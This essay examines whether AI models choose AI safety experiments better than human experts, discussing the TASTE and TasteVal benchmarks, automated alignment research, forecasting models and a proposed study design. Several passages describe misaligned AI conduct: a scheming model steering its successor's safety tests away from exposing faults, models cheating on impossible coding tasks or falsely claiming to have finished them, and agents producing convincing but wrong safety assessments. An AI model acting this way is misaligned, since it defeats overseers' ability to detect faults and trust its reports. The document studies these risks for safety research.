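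The agents' success also depended partly on people choosing a varied set of tests. When agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on it, but 2% and −12% on two others.

A third comparison in the same study uses the released Opus 4.8 as the human benchmark instead of a single human attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and achieved 65% of the possible safety improvement. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, achieved 72%. Sonnet 5 got close with about 2,400 training examples, but it was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these scores, while Anthropic's training had much broader aims.

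### Why do models lose on preferences and win on outcomes?

A difference in model quality can't explain the contrast, because Opus 4.8 powered the agents that beat the human ideas and also scored 55% on TASTE. Newer models didn't do consistently better on TASTE. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%. TASTE predates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

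Training can't explain the difference either, since neither study fine-tuned its models on past research outcomes or expert preferences. But a lack of training may be one reason the TASTE scores are so low. Fine-tuning greatly improved models' choices in the studies by Wen and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues. Examples in the prompt are a weak substitute for fine-tuning. Baig and colleagues found that models often used them to form crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked.

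The type of label probably explains part of the contrast. When expert preference is the label, a model loses a point for correctly predicting that an unpopular proposal would succeed. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) compare models' choices of research direction with those of papers' authors, without treating the human choice as the right answer. They also separate stable disagreement from choices that keep changing. Much of the disagreement persisted when they changed the prompts, and different models shared some preferences. Fable 5's low sensitivity to order suggests that many of its disagreements with the TASTE researchers are stable too. These could reflect worse judgement or just different judgement, and only running the proposals would show which.

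Outcome labels alone don't make models good at choosing between methods. Mule and colleagues took their labels from benchmark results, yet GPT-5 without fine-tuning still often picked the worse one.

The task seems to matter more. On TASTE, a model reads two proposals and chooses once, without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues' agents could fail more than a hundred times and still win with one good method. This fits the tentative evidence from TasteVal that models do worse without feedback. The agents' win is therefore good evidence that they can search effectively when they can run many tests, but weak evidence that they can tell in advance which experiment to run.

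The agents' records could help separate these explanations. Before training each method, an agent had to write a short paper describing it without results, and the method's score is now known. Researchers could pair methods for the same failure and ask both experts and models which one scored higher. This would keep TASTE's format but replace expert preference with a measured outcome. If models beat the experts here, the type of label would explain much of the contrast. If they did no better than on TASTE, the agents' earlier success probably came from feedback and repeated attempts. The experts' answers would also show how well their preferences predict which safety methods work.

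## When does a win justify saying that a model exceeds expert judgement on safety work?

To show that a model exceeds expert judgement on safety work, a study has to test it on real candidate safety experiments, compare it with a fair sample of experts, and use labels that record which experiments were actually worth running. Outscoring some experts on one test supports a much narrower claim. The table below lists claims from weakest to strongest, and each requires its own evidence in addition to the evidence for the claims above it.

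| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model chose better than these people on these candidates | The same candidates and labels for both sides, and no leaked answers |
| It chooses better than experts like these on tasks like this | Enough candidates and experts to rule out luck, and experts with adequate time, tools and practice |
| It chooses better on safety-relevant tasks | Candidates from safety research, realised outcomes as labels, a cost for missed faults, and a test on new kinds of system |
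| It is fit to replace the experts | A live trial in which dropping the experts does no harm, and a way to notice when the model starts choosing badly |

The system that Wen and colleagues built chose better than their experts' majority vote on 45 pairs, but that is probably too few to show that it would beat other experts on other pairs. One of the five topics was alignment, but the correct answer was still the method that won on more benchmarks, so even those pairs are weak evidence about which safety experiments are worth running.

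Even a large win on safety tasks wouldn't show that a group should drop its experts, because the group would still need to compare the model alone with experts who use it. Average accuracy on past candidates also wouldn't reveal a danger specific to safety work. A model covertly pursuing its own goal could choose well on every benchmark and still, when choosing safety tests for its successor, avoid the few that would expose the problem.

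### What agreement with experts can show

No model has yet matched the experts' estimated 77% on TASTE, where the labels are expert preferences. A future model that agreed with experts more often than they agree with each other would predict their preferences very well, but it could still have worse judgement than they do.

To see why, suppose experts share a view of which proposal in each pair is better. Each expert's answer matches the shared view with probability *q*, and their departures from it are unrelated. Two experts then agree with probability

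*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

which is 77% when *q* is about 87%. A model that had learned the shared view perfectly would agree with each expert 87% of the time, ten points more than the experts agree with each other.

Let *a* be the share of pairs on which the shared view favours the proposal that turns out better when both are run. The model is right with probability *a*. If an expert's departures from the shared view are unrelated to which proposal is better, the expert is right with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*).

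| How often the shared view is right | Model's accuracy | Single expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 72% |
| 60% | 60% | 57% |
| 40% | 40% | 43% |

The model's agreement with experts is 87% in every row. It is more accurate than a single expert only if the experts' shared view is right more than half the time, and preference labels can't show whether it is. Even in the top row, the model does better because it avoids individual experts' mistakes, as a large enough panel would, and not because it corrects errors the experts share.

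Baig and colleagues make the more modest claim that a model which predicts experts' judgements well could stand in for researchers' feedback and speed up their work. High agreement between the model and the experts would support this claim.

To show that a model has better judgement than experts, researchers would have to run the pairs of proposals on which the two disagree. If the model were right on 70% of these pairs, a study would need about 47 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage. If the model and the experts agreed on 87% of all pairs, they would have to judge about 360 pairs to produce 47 disagreements, but researchers would have to run at most 94 proposals.

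When a proposal is too expensive to run, researchers could check whether independent teams later confirmed the idea behind it, or whether a system developed a fault that a rejected test would have caught. This evidence takes longer to arrive and is less complete, but it doesn't depend on the opinions used to produce the labels.

### When a missed fault costs more than a test

A model can also have higher precision than the experts and still produce a worse result. Suppose a group has 100 proposed safety tests, and five of them would each reveal a different serious fault.

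| | Tests run | Faults found | Faults missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40 | 4 | 1 | 10% | 80% |
| Model | 20 | 3 | 2 | 15% | 60% |

If a test costs *t* and a missed fault costs *m*, the total costs are

experts: 40*t* + *m*

model: 20*t* + 2*m*

The two are equal when *m* = 20*t*. If a missed fault costs more than 20 test runs, the model is the worse choice, even though its precision is 1.5 times the experts'. At the roughly $2,700 per experiment that Si and colleagues paid to have an idea carried out, the threshold is $54,000. A serious fault in a widely used system could easily cost more than that. But if a later check would catch half of the missed faults in time, an uncaught fault would have to cost more than 40 test runs for the model to be the worse choice.

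The model may be too strict. To match the experts, the group could run 20 more tests from the model's list, which would need to find one of the two remaining faults. Picking those 20 at random would find one 44% of the time, so the model's ranking of the remaining tests would only have to be slightly better than chance. The totals therefore don't show whether the experts or the model would rank the tests better.

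The two lists may also complement each other. If the model found the fault that the experts missed, the group would find all five faults by running both lists, which would take at most 58 tests. That is at most 18 extra tests to find one additional serious fault.

Five faults are far too few to separate skill from luck. A study using McNemar's test needs about 84 faults for an 80% chance of telling 80% recall from 60%, if the model's and the experts' mistakes are unrelated. At one fault per 20 tests, the study would need about 1,700 proposed tests.

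### From measurable gains to research that pays off late

Most of the evidence for models comes from tasks where a score arrives quickly. The automated researchers that beat 28 people's ideas for fixing alignment failures could see the benchmark score after each attempt. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports that experiment, limits its results to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It doesn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it acknowledges that researchers at leading AI companies might have stronger ideas, given more time, resources and incentive.

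How far such results transfer depends on the type of safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, where there may be no experiment to settle a disagreement. A win on benchmark tasks is therefore reasonable evidence that a model is better than experts at choosing between training methods, but poor evidence that it is better at choosing between theories of how a future system might fail.

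Some safety questions have an outcome that nobody can safely wait for. Griffin (2026) suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can try something, observe the outcome and improve. A group can learn whether a new training method makes a model faster by using it, but it can't responsibly learn whether a powerful system is dangerous by giving the system the chance to cause a disaster.

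A model trained on past experiments may also have learned what worked on past systems, which may not work on new kinds of system. Its performance could drop on newer safety research, as the performance of Mule and colleagues' model did on newer results from other fields. For example, today's misaligned models often state their intentions in their written reasoning, so checking that reasoning looks like a good test. If later systems stopped stating their intentions, a model or an expert who had learned to favour such tests would choose badly.

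### The case that automated alignment research is harder than it looks

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They count steering research among these tasks, which includes both choosing directions and deciding whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Prioritising experiments is part of steering research.

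The argument starts from the fact that researchers can't directly measure whether an advanced system is safe, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

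Other sciences have recovered from serious errors of judgement. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 changed their minds. In alignment, researchers might correct such an error only after someone has released a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine results that are each correct. They imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose the model had a 50% chance of being a schemer before the tests, a model that isn't scheming would pass all ten, and a schemer would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, which would let a schemer pass every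 one, the probability falls only to about 17%.

Precision scores each candidate experiment separately, so comparing experts and models on precision can miss problems with the selection as a whole. For example, a model could pick ten experiments that all seem worthwhile but rest on the same assumption.

Skill at predicting results also doesn't guarantee skill at designing experiments. Bowkis and colleagues contrast predicting the outcomes of existing honesty tests with designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Training a model to predict outcomes is easier, but if the tests don't measure honesty well, the model learns to predict the outcomes of bad tests.

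Models are getting better at prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.608, and random variation makes an error below 0.211 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. But TasteVal has scores that researchers can trust, which much alignment research lacks.

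The argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of attempts. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they don't measure whether reviewers miss more mistakes in AI-written research than in research by people.

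### Leike's more optimistic view

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes the best case on the other side. He wrote *Alignment is not solved* before the paper by Bowkis and colleagues appeared, but it addresses the same problem. He argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could still read and understand that model's work, and the model could then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, so people wouldn't have to do that themselves.

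Leike also thinks that models could make up for weak research taste by trying many ideas, including ones an expert would reject, then filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. He says that decisions that depend on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's research time, so automating everything else would already help a great deal. He admits that his team has made little progress on getting models to do hard tasks without clear criteria.

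Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, objected in the comments under Leike's post that closely related models would share subtle errors, and that all research involves small judgement calls. Leike answered that people would keep checking the important results for some time, and that most of the small calls don't matter much. He agreed that models' weakness on these tasks is one of the main threats to the plan.

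Leike's answer is convincing where results are easy to check, and the automated researchers succeeded in roughly the way he describes. His answer is weaker where results are hard to check, because repeating an experiment removes random noise but doesn't correct a false assumption, and somebody still has to decide which results are important enough to check. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance, since a decision made in an hour can determine what a team does for six months.

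If Leike is right, a group could benefit greatly from models that choose experiments less well than experts do, as long as experiments are cheap to run and people can recognise a good result. He doesn't claim that models choose better than experts.

### Do models already have a doctoral student's research taste?

A commenter on an online forum cites the studies by Wen and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, and the earlier study in which reviewers preferred a model's ideas. The commenter concludes that models then about a year old, with reasonable fine-tuning or supporting software, already seemed roughly as good as a doctoral student from a top institution at research taste in machine learning, if not better.

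The claim that a model exceeds expert judgement on safety work is partly supported. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system did at least about as well as their panels of researchers at predicting which of two methods would score better on benchmarks. Judging by their publications, most of those researchers were probably at least as experienced as a typical doctoral student.

These results don't justify saying that a model has "research taste". The studies tested one system that wrote ideas and another that chose between them, and no single system showed both skills. None of the studies tested whether a model can find a problem worth solving. Reviewers also rated the model's ideas higher at first, but that lead disappeared once people carried the ideas out.

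TasteVal makes part of the conclusion more plausible for newer models. But it doesn't test the choice of problem either, and its evidence about Claude Opus 5.5 can't justify a claim about much older models.

### Does TasteVal support the jump from 51% to 88%?

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI progress might speed up. One of its possible outcomes is a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the one before.

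The calculation measures progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for general capability. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since GPT-5.2. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the model imply about 8 points per doubling. Replacing his figure with 4.6 raised the share of simulations ending in a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

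| Step | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The multiplier doubles every 4.6 points on TasteVal | Roughly, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 |
| Using 4.6 in the forecasting model gives 88% | Yes, if the model's other settings are right |
| The trend will continue | Unknown |
| Taste improves as fast in leading companies' research | Unknown, since that research is larger and often has slower feedback |
| Skill at choosing problems improves as fast | Unknown, since TasteVal doesn't measure it |

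The interval in the first row includes 8, the figure that 4.6 replaced, so the data don't rule out the older figure. One result slightly supports applying the trend to messier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring, an older and a newer model lost similar shares of their multipliers, so the rate of improvement between them changed little. But they tested only two models on four tasks. They call the whole exercise a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, which is the right way to read the 88%.

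Whether models beat experts hardly matters when calculating how quickly the multipliers double. If the human baseline had been twice as efficient, every multiplier would be roughly half as large, but the doubling time could stay the same. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the baseline's skill may still affect the trend somewhat.

A second forecasting model estimates when AI-driven progress could sustain itself. The estimate assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people. The result is much weaker if a third of the money still goes to them. The estimate therefore assumes that models are fit to replace experts, so it can't be evidence that they are.

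### A study that could support a claim about safety work

A study could use AI systems with known faults to test whether a model chooses safety tests better than experts do. An independent team would prepare 60 systems and write ten proposed tests for each, two of which would reveal a serious fault. Some faults should be planted and others accidental, because planted faults may be unusually easy or hard to guess. The team would run all 600 tests, so that the results of rejected tests are known too.

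| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version, with no access to the results |
| Experts | 20 safety researchers, each ranking the tests for 15 systems |
| Preparation | 50 solved examples for each expert, and any amount of older data for the model |
| Tools | Literature search throughout, and the experts' usual AI tools on half of their systems |
| New systems | All 60 of a kind missing from the solved examples and the model's training data, such as groups of agents instead of single assistants |
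| Main measure | Share of faults found by the top four tests for each system |
| Analysis | Registered in advance, with an interval that allows for the choice of both systems and experts |

The experts and the model both run four tests per system, so neither can gain by being stricter, and finding more faults is better however serious a missed fault is. Choosing tests at random would find 40% of the faults. The full rankings would also show precision at any given recall.

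If results within a system have a correlation of 0.3, the 120 faults provide about as much information as 92 independent ones. That is just enough to distinguish 80% recall from 60%. Detecting a ten-point gap would require about four times as many systems. At ten minutes per test, the experts' work would take 500 hours and cost $75,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Building the systems and running the tests would add to that cost.

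Safety research whose value takes years to become clear needs a different test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of real projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, and comparing how well agents and people continue the projects. Researchers could stop each record at a decision point, ask both agents and people which experiment to run next, and run any chosen experiments that the original team never tried.
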